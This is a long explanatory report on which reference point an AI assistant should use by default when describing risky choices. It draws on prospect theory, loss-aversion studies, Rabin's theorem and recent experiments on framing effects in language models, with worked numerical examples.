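# Default reference points for AI assistants that present risky options

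## Why describing a risky option usually sets a reference point

A reference point is the level against which an outcome counts as a gain or a loss. An employee who expected a $5,000 bonus and receives $3,000 may well feel $2,000 short, while a colleague who expected nothing is delighted with the same sum. Since the 1970s, psychologists and economists have studied how reference points affect decisions under risk, where an option can lead to several outcomes, each with some probability.

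Users ask AI assistants about risky decisions, such as those involving investments, treatments, job offers and legal claims. Verbs like "lose", "save" and "give up" presuppose a starting level, as does a plus or minus sign in front of a sum. An assistant that writes "you could lose $2,000" has therefore set a reference point, whether or not its developers considered this. It could avoid such wording by listing only totals, but people seldom talk about risk that way, and a user who knows their bank balance can still work out the gain or loss.

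### Two problems with the same final amounts

Expected utility theory, the standard economic account of choice under risk, assigns a value to each outcome and weights that value by the outcome's probability. Economists usually treat the outcomes as final amounts of wealth, so it doesn't matter how much of the total a person already had and how much they gained.

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) reported a pair of results that this account cannot explain. Respondents made hypothetical choices involving amounts in Israeli pounds; the median family then earned about 3,000 a month. One group of 70 imagined receiving 1,000 on top of whatever they owned, then chose between a sure gain of 500 and a 50% chance of gaining 1,000; 84% took the sure gain. A second group of 68 imagined receiving 2,000, then chose between a sure loss of 500 and a 50% chance of losing 1,000; 69% took the gamble.

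Adding the initial gift to each outcome shows that the two groups faced the same choice. In both problems, the sure option leaves a person 1,500 richer than before the gift, and the gamble leaves them either 1,000 or 2,000 richer, with equal chances. Anyone who considered only the final amounts would answer both problems the same way. The respondents seem to have ignored the gift, because both options included it, and judged the rest as a gain in one problem and a loss in the other.

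Each group in this experiment saw only one problem, so no individual contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, the percentages imply that at least 53% of people would take the sure amount in one problem and the gamble in the other.

The 1979 pair varied both the wording and the size of the gift. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, varied only the wording, which is closer to what an assistant does. Their respondents chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the first was described as saving 200 people for certain and the second as having a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the first. A second group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. When the first meant that 400 people would die for certain and the second offered a one-in-three chance that nobody would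 die, 78% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians, so an inability to do the arithmetic does not explain it.

Each of those two versions is a frame, meaning one of several descriptions of the same options, outcomes and probabilities.

### Loss aversion, and an example

Kahneman and Tversky's alternative, prospect theory, measures value from a reference point instead of from zero wealth. Its value function has diminishing sensitivity, meaning that the step from 0 to 500 feels larger than the step from 500 to 1,000. This is enough to produce the 1979 reversal, because a sure gain of 500 is worth more than half as much as a gain of 1,000, and a sure loss of 500 hurts more than half as much as a loss of 1,000.

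The value function has a kink at the reference point and is steeper for losses than for gains. This steeper slope represents loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. The coefficient lambda measures how many times more weight the loss gets. Loss aversion matters most when a single gamble can end on either side of the reference point, as many investments and career moves can.

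The most frequently quoted value of lambda, 2.25, comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992). They recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, who made choices at a computer in three one-hour sessions. They fitted a value function to each student's answers, and the median lambda was 2.25. The raw answers show a similar degree of loss aversion. To accept an even chance of losing $100, the median student wanted a possible gain of $202, and for a possible loss of $150, a gain of $280. The sample was small and unusual, and the students received a flat $25 regardless of their choices, so this report uses 2.25 as an example value, not as a constant of human nature.

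Now take a user who has $50,000 and may accept a 50-50 chance to gain $3,000 or lose $2,000. The expected value, which is the average result over many repetitions, is 0.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 2,000 = +$500. To score the gamble as a loss-averse person might, let *x* be the final amount minus the reference point, and let

*v(x)* = *x* if *x* is zero or more

*v(x)* = 2.25*x* if *x* is below zero.

With the reference point at $50,000, the gamble scores

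0.5 × 3,000 − 0.5 × 2.25 × 2,000 = 1,500 − 2,250 = −750.

Declining scores zero, so this user declines and gives up $500 on average. For them, the possible gain would have to be $4,500 to balance the possible loss. A user with a lambda below 1.5 would accept the gamble as it stands.

The user's refusal depends on the reference point. Suppose the same user, with the same money, odds and lambda, takes $48,000 as the reference point, perhaps because the account stood there last month. Declining now counts as a gain of $2,000. The gamble yields a gain of $5,000 or nothing, which scores 2,500, so the user accepts. Any reference point at or below $48,000 gives the gamble the same 500-point lead, because no outcome is then a loss.

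This simplified straight-line function keeps the kink but leaves out the bend, so it gives a sure 500 and an even chance of 1,000 the same score and can't reproduce the 1979 reversal. The 1992 estimates include a bend by raising each amount to the power 0.88. With that change, the gamble measured from $50,000 scores about −330 instead of −750. Tversky and Kahneman also found that people treat a 50% chance as somewhat less than a half, but including this only moves the score to about −340. The user declines in every version, and readers can check the simple one by hand.

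### Five candidates for the default

The default frame is the description an assistant uses when a user asks "should I take this?" without requesting a particular one. Choosing it involves setting a reference point and deciding how many risks to consider together. Narrow bracketing means judging each risk alone. Broad bracketing means judging it together with the other risks the person faces, so a $2,000 loss on one may be weighed against a gain on another.

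There are five main proposals:

- The assistant could use a status-quo reference point, which is what the user holds now, and describe the gamble as $3,000 up or $2,000 down.
- It could give a final-state description, which lists the totals the user would end up with ($53,000 or $48,000, against $50,000 for declining) and names no gain or loss.
- It could use an expectation-based reference point, which is what the user recently believed would happen, so that for someone who had counted on having $52,000 by now, declining appears as a shortfall of $2,000.
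- It could offer a portfolio view, which shows the combined outcomes of many risks or periods instead of this gamble alone.
- It could let the user set the reference point, or show the gamble from several.

All five can be accurate, but they tend to produce different choices, so a designer needs a standard for judging which choice serves the user better. The user's actual choice cannot be that standard when it changes with the wording. A common candidate is the user's reflective preference, meaning what they would choose after fully understanding the options and noticing any inconsistency in their own choices. This idea is related to reflective equilibrium, the philosophers' term for a state in which someone's principles and particular judgments no longer conflict. It is an open question whether people already have a settled reflective preference about a gamble like this one.

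### Why an assistant's default matters

A financial adviser who habitually talks about losses affects that adviser's clients. An AI assistant's habits come from its training and its developer's instructions, and they recur wherever users ask similar questions. As a hypothetical example, if one wording changed the decision of one user in twenty, and a million users asked, it would change 50,000 decisions. Nobody has measured the true rate for an AI assistant. Clients can sometimes infer a human adviser's opinion from the choice of words. Human advisers also have different habits of speech, whose effects may partly cancel out, while users of a single assistant mostly get the same habit.

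The evidence is mixed on whether AI assistants are themselves swayed by gain and loss wording. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) presented pairs of gambles to 20 language models and 360 people. Reasoning models, defined in the study as those trained in mathematical reasoning, were largely insensitive to the wording, while conversational models were highly sensitive to it, much more so than people. In *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, Chandramouli and Gernand (2026) also found this sensitivity when they asked the models to answer directly. Loss wording reduced the proportion of safe choices by 27 percentage points in the least affected model and 79 in the most affected.

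Reasoning may not solve the problem. For *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) wrote 240 high-stakes scenarios about health, money, careers and legal claims, and stated the same probability either as a chance of success (gain wording) or as a chance of not succeeding (loss wording). Across seven models, the wording changed the recommendation (yes, no or uncertain) in 32.4% of matched sets. Reversals between yes and no were rare, at 0.63%. The most common change was from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which belongs to the steady group in the study by Ge and colleagues, changed its recommendation in 32.6% of sets.

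The two results are compatible. The gambles in the first study had exact payoffs, so a model can choose by calculating which option has the higher average. A question about whether to accept a treatment can't be settled that way, so the wording can affect the answer more. If this explanation is right, the finding about advice is more relevant, because few users ask about gambles with exact payoffs.

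Zhang and colleagues also had people rate 140 pairs of responses without knowing which wording had prompted them. The raters judged that the models presented the action as riskier after loss wording (3.51 versus 3.24 on a five-point scale). So a user's phrasing can affect how risky the assistant makes an action sound. In a smaller test with three models, converting the probability to a standard form cut changes of recommendation from 34.2% to 6.7%. This step takes little effort, and the result suggests that a developer could hold a default frame fairly constant after choosing one.

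These experiments measured what models choose or recommend when someone else supplies the frame. None recorded which reference point a model adopts when it describes a gamble unprompted, or tested whether that description changed a user's decision. They also didn't include the strongest models of late 2026.

### What developers' published rules cover

Two leading developers publish long documents on how their models should behave, and both documents bear on framing without resolving it.

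An early-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec contained the rule "Assume an objective point of view", which *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by Mowshowitz lists among the defaults that a user may change. In the October 2025 version, *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI committed not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or "for undermining human autonomy". The current version, dated 29 October 2026, arranges the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) says that supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

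In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the old and new texts line by line and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice. The Model Spec states OpenAI's aims. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (KIberblick, 2026), a German report on the update, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

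Anthropic published its equivalent for the Claude models, *Claude’s constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), in January 2026. It goes further on wording and asks Claude not to create false impressions, including through deceptive framing or selective emphasis of true facts, and not to persuade people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or biases.

Neither OpenAI's five values nor Anthropic's constitution specifies a reference point for gains and losses, and the general rules don't imply one. "You could lose $2,000" and "you would still have $48,000" are both true, and an assistant could say either in good faith without hiding anything. The rule against exploiting biases comes closest to settling which to use, but it applies to loss aversion only if loss aversion is a bias. If loss aversion is instead a concern the user would stand by, an assistant that words the gamble to obscure the loss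 would need to justify doing so.

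## Measuring outcomes from what the user has now

The most familiar of the five proposals is to measure outcomes from what the user has now. If the $50,000 user declines the gamble, that counts as no change.

There are good reasons to measure outcomes from what the user has now. The user can check a bank balance or a salary, whereas an assistant would have to guess at hopes and expectations. This wording also makes clear what the user could lose by gambling, and it adds no target of the assistant's own. If the assistant decided that the user ought to have $55,000 and measured from there, every option would look like a shortfall, and a loss-averse user would accept the gamble to get closer to a goal they never chose.

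Many people also already seem to judge risky choices from what they have now. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) gave 139 students and employees of a Moldovan university 70 choices between pairs of options. Participants had a one-in-three chance of playing one choice for real, for up to about a week's average salary. The researchers estimated that about 30% behaved as if they measured outcomes from the status quo, and another 30% from the largest amount they could be sure of getting. In *Reference Point Formation*, Koedijk, Noussair and colleagues compared three possible reference points and found that the status quo was the most common, ahead of a figure stated by the experimenter and the average earnings of peers.

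The two most common rules in the Moldovan study were to measure outcomes from the status quo and to measure them from the largest amount a person could get for sure. For the user with $50,000, both reference points are $50,000, because declining guarantees that amount and the gamble guarantees only $48,000. If the Moldovan percentages applied to users of AI assistants, around 60% would measure from $50,000 without any prompting. But the participants were 22 years old on average, and every payoff was positive, so those who measured from the status quo never faced a loss.

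### Three prices for the same share

"What you have now" can be hard to define. In a 1952 paper, the economist Harry Markowitz measured gains and losses from a person's "customary wealth". According to Baillon and colleagues, he admitted that he had no formula for calculating it when it differed from present wealth.

Suppose a user bought a share at $80, saw it reach $120, and now asks whether to sell it at $100. Selling is a $20 gain compared with what they paid, a $20 loss compared with the peak, which they may have got used to, and neither compared with what a buyer would pay today.

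The label can affect the decision. Suppose the share is equally likely to be worth $112 or $92 next month, an average of $102. The table shows both options' scores under the straight-line value function with a lambda of 2.25.

| Reference point | Selling at $100 | Score for selling | Score for keeping |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80 (purchase price) | A gain of $20 | 20 | 22 |
| $120 (highest price) | A loss of $20 | −45 | −40.5 |
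| $100 (today's price) | Neither | 0 | −3 |

This user keeps the share if they measure from $80 or $120, and sells if they measure from $100. Every outcome is a gain from $80 and a loss from $120, so in both cases they choose the option with the higher average. The share can end up on either side of the reference point only when they measure from $100, and then the possible $8 loss outweighs the possible $12 gain.

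A designer might choose today's price because anyone can look it up. But the lecture slides *Reference Point Effects* list "what you currently have" and "what you get if you do nothing" as different reference points, and the two can lead to different descriptions of the same option. If our investor does nothing, they'll have a share of uncertain value, not $100. The same problem can arise in medical decisions. If a patient's eyesight will get worse without treatment, a drug that keeps it stable changes nothing compared with today but is a large gain compared with doing nothing. "You would stay as you are" and "you would keep sight that you would otherwise lose" are both true. An assistant that uses this default needs to say which baseline it means, for example "compared with today's price of $100" or "compared with having no treatment".

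### How the assistant presents declining

Even with an agreed baseline, people's willingness to take a risk depends on how the choice presents what they currently have. *On the descriptive value of loss aversion in decisions under risk* (Ert and Erev, 2013) compares two earlier studies of the same gamble, a 50% chance to win $2,000 and a 50% chance to lose $500. Redelmeier and Tversky (1992) asked people to imagine an opportunity to play it, and 45% said they would. In *The rejection of attractive gambles, loss aversion, and the lemon avoidance heuristic* (Ert and Erev, 2008), people chose between two listed options, $0 with certainty and the gamble, and 78% chose the gamble.

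Both versions involve the same money, and anyone who turns down the gamble ends up where they started. Loss aversion of the usual size can't explain the lower figure either. At a typical lambda of 2.25, the gamble is worth 1,000 − 562.5 = +437.5, and only a person with a lambda above 4 would refuse it. Either more than half of the 1992 respondents were that loss averse, or something about being offered a gamble put them off.

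Since the two percentages come from separate studies, differences between the participants may explain some of the gap. Ert and Erev also tested the format on a single group of students, who saw both versions among 17 problems and knew that one problem would count for real money. The gamble was an even chance to win or lose 1,000 agorot, about $2.70. 32% accepted it when asked whether they wanted to play, and 49% chose it when the other option was a sure zero. The gap disappeared in a second group, who read the same sum as 10 shekels (53% and 52%), so the format seems to have mattered only when the numbers looked large.

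Listing a sure zero did not make most people willing to bet when the stakes were actually higher. In another experiment with 46 students, 48% risked 10 shekels on an even bet, but only 22% risked 100 shekels (about $27). People may become more cautious as the sums grow. Loss aversion may not be the reason, because even when the gamble involved no loss, only 26% preferred an even chance of 200 shekels or nothing to a sure 100.

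None of these experiments involved an AI assistant, but the format of the question is relevant to one. Users tend to ask "should I take this?", the form that produced more refusals. An assistant could answer the question as asked or set out two options, "decline and keep your $50,000" and "accept and have an even chance of gaining $3,000 or losing $2,000". Both replies measure from the same $50,000 but might lead to different decisions, so a rule that specifies only the reference point doesn't settle which reply to give.

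### Small losses and larger ones

Findings like these have led some researchers to doubt that loss aversion is a general feature of risky choice. Mrkva, Johnson and colleagues defended it in *Moderating Loss Aversion* with five samples totalling 17,720 people. One sample was 360 European car buyers, and the others were large surveys of American households. Three of the surveys asked about investments with an even chance of winning $100 or losing $10, $25, $50 or $100. Only 25% of respondents would risk $50, and about 4% would risk $100. The median lambda was 2.0. Lack of money doesn't explain the refusals, since only 22% of millionaires would risk $50 to win $100.

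People with relevant knowledge and experience were less loss averse, though their loss aversion did not disappear. Car buyers who knew a lot about one feature, such as fuel economy, were less loss averse about that feature but not about others. In the American surveys, experience with household finances had a tiny effect, about 0.03 standard deviations. Age and education had larger effects, and loss aversion was higher among older people and people with less education. These are correlations, so they don't show that teaching people about investments would change their choices. They do suggest that a default that highlights losses would affect users somewhat more if they know less about the decision.

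Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*, argued that the way Mrkva and colleagues asked their questions inflated the results. Mrkva and colleagues estimated lambda by dividing the possible gain by the smallest loss that a person refused to risk. Most of the losses on their lists were smaller than the gain, so even careless answers would suggest loss aversion. Zeif and Yechiam calculated that someone who answered the $100 questions at random would have an average lambda of 3.47. The actual averages in the American surveys were between 3.3 and 3.7, so they are poor evidence of loss aversion. People also became much less willing to take the bet as the loss grew. This is better evidence, because random answers would not have produced such a large drop.

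Zeif and Yechiam first repeated the original task online and got a similar result, with only 23% accepting an even bet of $6. They then ran five studies with 2,001 people in which the losses were spread evenly above and below the gain and appeared in random order. With this design, about half took the $6 bet. In the study that varied the stakes most directly, 64% took an even bet of $10, 50% took one of $20 and 35% took one of $40. The average lambda was 1.16 for losses around $40 and 1.54 for losses around $100. Wording had a smaller effect in the same direction as in Ert and Erev's experiment. For the $6 gambles, lambda averaged 1.00 when people had to accept or reject, and 0.84 when they chose between the gamble and "get 0".

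About 5% of respondents in the American survey that used smaller sums accepted an even bet of $20, compared with half of Zeif and Yechiam's participants. The samples may explain some of this gap, because the surveys drew on American households at random, while Zeif and Yechiam recruited people who regularly take part in online studies. Most choices in both projects were hypothetical. When Zeif and Yechiam used real money, 69% of participants took the $6 bet, but they were gambling with $8 that the researchers had just given them.

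Other evidence doesn't settle the matter. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean lambda of 1.955. Zeif and Yechiam cite a narrower analysis by Walasek and colleagues that estimated lambda at 1.31, and note that the kind of list they criticise is among the most popular methods in the field. Mrkva and colleagues respond to the claim that loss aversion is really attachment to the status quo by citing at least ten articles that found loss aversion in choices between two lotteries, where neither option was to keep the status quo.

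Both sides find that most people turn down an even bet of $100, so the dispute about small sums matters less for the larger decisions people are likely to bring to an assistant. The size of lambda still matters. The $50,000 user's gamble scores −500 with a lambda of 2.0, which is a clear refusal, but −40 with a lambda of 1.54, where a slightly better offer would change the answer. Neither study included losses as large as $2,000.

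### The safer option as the reference point

Mellers and Yin (2023), in *Reference-Point Theory*, proposed that people who choose between a sure thing and a gamble measure outcomes from the sure thing, whether or not it is what they have now. When the choice is whether to accept a gamble, the reference point is refusing it. The user who refuses still has $50,000 but may feel relief or regret, and Mellers and Yin argue that this feeling affects how much a loss would hurt.

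Mellers and Yin asked 1,200 people about hypothetical even bets of $5 to $500. Participants said whether they would take the bet, then rated how they would feel about taking it, refusing it, winning and losing, on a scale from −5 to 5. The researchers counted a person as loss averse if their rating fell more from refusing to losing than it rose from refusing to winning. By this measure, 91% of those who felt good about refusing were loss averse, compared with none of those who felt bad about it.

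Much of that contrast follows from the arithmetic. Suppose two people both rate winning at 4 and losing at −4. If one rates refusing at 1, losing is a drop of 5 and winning is a rise of 3, which counts as loss aversion. If the other rates refusing at −1, the drop is 3 and the rise is 5. The choices are more informative. Of those who felt good about refusing, 80% turned down the bet, compared with 36% of those who felt bad. But people gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have felt good about refusing because they had just done it. The theory matched 78% of choices, compared with 59% for prospect theory, but it used each person's own ratings, while prospect theory predicted that everyone would refuse.

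The idea is still useful when neither option leaves the user in their present position. Suppose someone's $45,000 job is ending, and they must choose between a secure job at $50,000 and one that is equally likely to pay $40,000 or $60,000. Measured from the old salary, the secure job is a $5,000 gain, and the risky job is either a $15,000 gain or a $5,000 loss. Measured from the secure offer, the risky job is either a $10,000 gain or a $10,000 loss. If Mellers and Yin are right, most people would measure from the secure offer and have no use for an assistant's repeated comparisons with the old salary.

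### Does this default favour inaction?

The main objection to the status-quo reference point is that it counts whatever a change might take away as a loss, but counts whatever the user misses by not changing only as a forgone gain. A loss-averse user who judges every job offer and investment the way the gamble that scored −750 was judged could miss out on a lot over a lifetime.

The default favours whichever option can't end below the reference point. That option can be an action, as it was for the share measured from today's price, where it was selling. But when the choice is whether to take a new job or make a new investment, it is usually to say no.

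Defenders can reply that users may have good reason to demand more before they give something up. In their 2008 paper, Ert and Erev suggested that people who reject attractive gambles behave as if they were filtering out spam. The person proposing a deal often knows more about it than the recipient, and an unusually generous offer may have a hidden fault. People who habitually refuse such offers miss a few good deals but avoid many bad ones. A user's finances can also make a loss matter more than a larger gain, since losing $2,000 might leave them unable to pay the rent while gaining $3,000 might change little.

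Suspicion of the offer is a reason for caution only when the odds are in doubt. If the user knows that the chances are even and could easily afford the loss, a refusal has to rest on loss aversion itself, and whether that is a mistake is a separate dispute. An assistant can at least make clear whether the odds are known or are only the seller's estimate. If it says "the seller puts your chances at 50%" instead of "you have a 50% chance", the user has grounds to ask for better terms.

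## Describing only the final amounts

Describing only the final amounts avoids favouring inaction because it doesn't treat any option as the starting level. The user with $50,000 sees only that accepting would leave them with either $53,000 or $48,000, and that declining would leave them with $50,000.

The argument for this default comes from expected utility theory and relies on an assumption that *Prospect Theory* calls "asset integration." Under this assumption, people add each possible outcome to what they already own and accept a gamble only if the expected utility of the resulting totals is higher than the utility of their present wealth. If only the totals matter, the word "lose" gives users no information they need, and it may change their choice.

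Tversky and Kahneman did much to show that people's choices depend on how the options are described, but they still considered it essential to rational choice that the description make no difference. They found that people follow this principle when they can easily see that it applies, but often break it otherwise. Listing the final amounts makes it easy to see that the principle applies, and would have made the two 1979 problems identical.

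Expected utility theory doesn't advise everyone to take the gamble. The answer depends on how quickly extra money loses its value as a person gets richer. A common assumption is logarithmic utility, under which a given percentage change matters equally at any level of wealth. The gamble is then worth the certain amount *x* for which

ln *x* = 0.5 ln 53,000 + 0.5 ln 48,000,

so *x* = √(53,000 × 48,000) ≈ 50,438. This is $438 more than the user would have after declining, so they accept, unlike the loss-averse user who measured from $50,000.

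A loss still matters more than an equal gain in this theory, but how much more depends on the person's wealth. *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2022) illustrates this with a fictional man, Ed, whose utility is the square root of his wealth. When Ed has €1,000, losing €100 reduces his utility 1.05 times as much as gaining €100 would increase it. When he has only €100, the ratio is 2.4. Someone whom a loss would ruin therefore has a good reason to refuse, and can see that reason in the final amounts.

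### Rabin's theorem

Many people refuse small favourable bets even when they could easily afford to lose. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved that the falling value of extra money can't sensibly explain this if they would refuse at every level of wealth. *Resolving Rabin's Paradox* (Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues, 2017) discusses one of his cases, in which a person turns down an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, however wealthy they are. If this person maximises expected utility, they must also turn down any even bet that could lose them $100, however much they could win.

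The reasoning assumes that each extra dollar is worth no more than the one before:

1. Refusing the bet means that the next $11 is worth no more to the person than the last $10 they own. Call the value of that last $10 one unit.
2. If they were $11 richer, they would refuse again, so the second $11 is worth no more than the $10 just below it. Those $10 are worth at most 10/11 of the first $11, because they leave out its most valuable dollar. The second $11 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a unit.
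3. Each further $11 is worth at most 10/11 of the one before. The series 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … adds up to 11, so even an unlimited prize is worth no more than 11 units.
4. Losing $100 means losing ten blocks of $10, each worth at least one unit. The person would also refuse the bet if they were poorer, which implies that the blocks become at least 10% more valuable with every $20 lost. The total cost is at least 12.2 units, more than any prize could be worth.

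The same steps apply to the user with $50,000. Suppose they cared only about totals and would refuse the gamble to win $3,000 or lose $2,000 whenever their wealth was $46,000 or more. Any prize, however large, would then be worth at most three times as much to them as their last $2,000, while the $6,000 they could lose would be worth at least three and a half times as much. So they would have to refuse an even chance of winning $10 million or losing $6,000.

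Hardly anyone would refuse that, so a general reluctance to take small bets must have some other cause. The theorem doesn't identify the cause or show that refusing is a mistake. It also doesn't apply to someone who refuses only when they are poor. For example, a user with logarithmic utility would refuse the gamble to gain $3,000 or lose $2,000 if they had less than $6,000, and accept it if they had more.

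The problem also arises with health. Many health economists assume that people maximise expected utility, but Lipman and Attema (2019) point out in *Rabin's paradox for health outcomes* that, under this assumption, refusing moderate gambles implies absurd levels of risk aversion.

### Experiments on the cause

Rabin suspected that the cause was loss aversion. Bleichrodt and colleagues tested this with 77 students in Rotterdam, eight of whom played one of their choices for real money. 88% of the students said they would not play an even bet to win €11 or lose €10.

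One possible explanation is that people treat a 50% chance of winning as if it were smaller. The researchers measured this tendency in each student and raised the chance of winning to compensate, to 63% on average. The bet now had an average expected value of more than €3, but 74% of the students still refused it.

A more direct test used two choices with the same final amounts. In one version, students would receive an extra €11 and then choose between no further change and a roughly even chance of winning €11 or losing €10. In the other, they would receive an extra €1 and then choose between a certain €10 and a roughly even chance of €21 or nothing. In both versions, the safe option left them €11 better off, and the risky option left them either €22 or €1 better off. In the first version, where the risky option included a loss, 78% of students chose the safe option, compared with 62% in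 the second.

Expected utility over final wealth can't explain this difference, but reference dependence can. Bleichrodt and colleagues concluded that, for bets that could end in a gain or a loss, reference dependence explains Rabin's paradox and other departures from expected utility contribute nothing. The 62% matters more for an assistant's default because it suggests that removing the loss from a description removes only part of people's caution. The researchers expected some caution to remain because people tend to be pessimistic about their chances of winning and some students may have used the certain €10 as their reference point.

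### Which total should the assistant show?

The example so far has counted all of the user's $50,000. Suppose the assistant instead counts only a bank account that holds $5,000. The final amounts are then $8,000 or $3,000 if the user accepts, and $5,000 if the user declines. The same logarithmic rule now gives the opposite answer.

| Total counted | Final amounts if the user accepts | Equivalent certain amount | Compared with declining |
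|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 (one account) | $8,000 or $3,000 | $4,899 | −$101 |
| $50,000 (all savings) | $53,000 or $48,000 | $50,438 | +$438 |
| $800,000 (savings, home and future pay) | $803,000 or $798,000 | $800,496 | +$496 |

The user declines the risky option if the assistant's total includes only one account, and accepts it if the total includes more. The choice of total therefore affects the decision much as a reference point would, even though all the totals can be accurate and none of the descriptions mentions a loss.

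A sensible approach is to count the money the user could draw on if the gamble went badly. If $45,000 of the savings is in a pension that the user can't touch for 20 years, the $5,000 account may better indicate whether they can pay the rent. If they could move the money tomorrow, counting only the account makes them look much poorer than they are. An assistant often knows only about the account the user mentioned, but that is a poor reason to leave out the rest of their savings.

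Economists have also disagreed about which total is the right one. Schechter (2006) explains in *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* that some replied to Rabin that his theorem is a problem for the utility of wealth but not for the utility of income. Bleichrodt and colleagues treat "utility of income" as another name for reference dependence, because it values each outcome as a change. If they are right, a designer can't use this reply to defend final-state descriptions.

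Income can also be a final amount, such as the yearly sum a retired person will live on. In PSCA's *Future of Retirement Income* (2019), an interview published by a US trade association for workplace retirement plans, the finance scholar Zvi Bodie urged plans to encourage people to think "in terms of income levels instead of wealth levels". The two can give different impressions of the same risk, because a $500,000 fund might keep its value while falling interest rates reduce the yearly income it can buy.

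### Letting people choose a range of final incomes

Retirement savers usually choose from a list of funds and may find it hard to foresee the incomes those funds will produce. In a study by Benartzi and Thaler, only 20% of people preferred the range of outcomes from their own investments to the range that the median member of their plan would get. *Choosing Outcomes versus Choosing Products* (Goldstein, Johnson and Sharpe, 2008) cites this result and offers an alternative, the Distribution Builder, in which people choose the range of final incomes directly.

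The screen has rows for retirement incomes from 0% to 200% of the user's income just before retirement. The user arranges 100 markers on these rows. One marker represents the user, but they don't know which, so 20 markers on the 60% row mean a 20% chance of that income. A budget based on market prices prevents them from putting every marker at the top. They can guarantee themselves 75% by putting every marker on that row, or risk a lower income for a chance of a higher one. One arrangement within the budget has an 11% chance of less than 75% and a 70% chance of more. When the user has finished, markers disappear one at a time until one remains, showing the income they would have received.

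The researchers asked 152 American adults (average age 42) to build two distributions each. People's choices were fairly consistent. Estimates of risk aversion from the two distributions correlated at 0.70, and among people who returned a year later, the correlation between years was 0.43. The estimates also helped predict which of several ready-made distributions a person would prefer.

Yet participants still seemed to use a reference point. The researchers had told them that 75% was a typical goal and had highlighted that row. It was also the income participants could guarantee. In 55% of the distributions, 75% was the most common outcome. In another version, the budget guaranteed only 60% while the recommended goal stayed at 75%, and the markers bunched at both 60% and 75%.

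Goldstein and colleagues estimated a median lambda of 1.8 from this bunching, which they called a rough approximation. Someone who puts many markers on one row may simply want a predictable income. The estimate also leaves out 50 of the 620 distributions. These had no markers below 75%, so they probably came from some of the most cautious participants.

The study had no comparison group that chose from a list of funds or saw the outcomes as gains and losses, so it can't show that the tool improved decisions. It does suggest that one prominent total can become a reference point. An assistant that starts with "you have $50,000 now" and then lists the other totals may likewise make $50,000 the reference point.

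### Do readers turn totals back into gains and losses?

Kahneman and Tversky (1984) considered it psychologically unrealistic to represent a $20 coin toss as a choice between levels of total wealth. They argued that people normally think of fairly small outcomes as gains and losses. A user who reads "$48,000" beside "$50,000" can easily subtract one from the other and see a gain or loss of $2,000.

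In an experiment by Cox and colleagues (2013), described by Bleichrodt and colleagues, 41 German students chose between a certain amount and an even chance of getting €110 more or €100 less. At €50,000, for example, the gamble would end in €50,110 or €49,900. Most students chose the certain amount at all six levels tested, from €3,000 to €110,000, although they had only a small chance of playing for real. Caution about such small differences makes little sense for someone who considers only totals, but it is easy to explain if the students treated the certain amount as their reference point.

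So an assistant that lists totals can't expect users to stop thinking about losses. Listing totals may still reduce the effect of wording, as removing the loss did in Rotterdam. But that experiment described small sums and left out the students' other money, so it didn't test a description of total wealth. No study has tested whether users of an AI assistant decide differently when it gives them totals.

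Defenders can also say that giving only the final amounts lets users choose their own reference point. Someone who had been counting on $52,000 can compare the totals with that figure, without the assistant repeatedly telling them that $50,000 is the starting level. In practice this freedom is limited, because the assistant has to state what users would have if they declined, and that figure is the easiest one to compare against.

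### Does this default hide the loss?

Someone who wants to know whether they could lose money may feel that the assistant avoids the question by answering "$48,000". The usual reply is that the assistant has hidden nothing, since it also gives the total for declining and the user can work out the difference.

That reply is less convincing when the totals are large. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) gives the example of a bet that leaves a person with either $1,001,000 or $999,999, which is a gain of $1,000 or a loss of $1 from the status quo. The totals make it harder to notice how much larger the possible gain is, so this default can hide how good a bet is as well as how dangerous one is.

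An assistant can describe what each total would mean for the user. Goldstein and colleagues took no position on whether reference dependence is a mistake in retirement decisions, and noted that people have to keep paying their mortgages. An assistant could write "with $3,000 you couldn't make your next two mortgage payments". This describes a final state, and it explains better than "you could lose $2,000" why the bad outcome matters.

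This doesn't help a user who could easily afford the loss but would hate it. The totals leave out part of what the bad outcome would be like for them. Whether an assistant should mention the loss unprompted depends on how much weight that feeling deserves. But a default applies only until the user asks for something else. If they ask whether they could lose money, the assistant should say that they could lose $2,000.

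## Matching the reference point to what the user expected

A user who expected to have $52,000 by now may feel $2,000 short on reading "$50,000", even if the assistant lists only totals. An assistant that used $52,000 as its reference point would mention the shortfall and describe winning the gamble as ending up only $1,000 above what the user expected.

The best-known version of this idea is in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences* (2006), by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin. It proposed that people measure outcomes from what they recently believed would happen. For example, someone who misses a concert feels worse if they had expected to go. Measuring from the status quo can't explain that difference, because the status quo is the same whether or not they expected to go.

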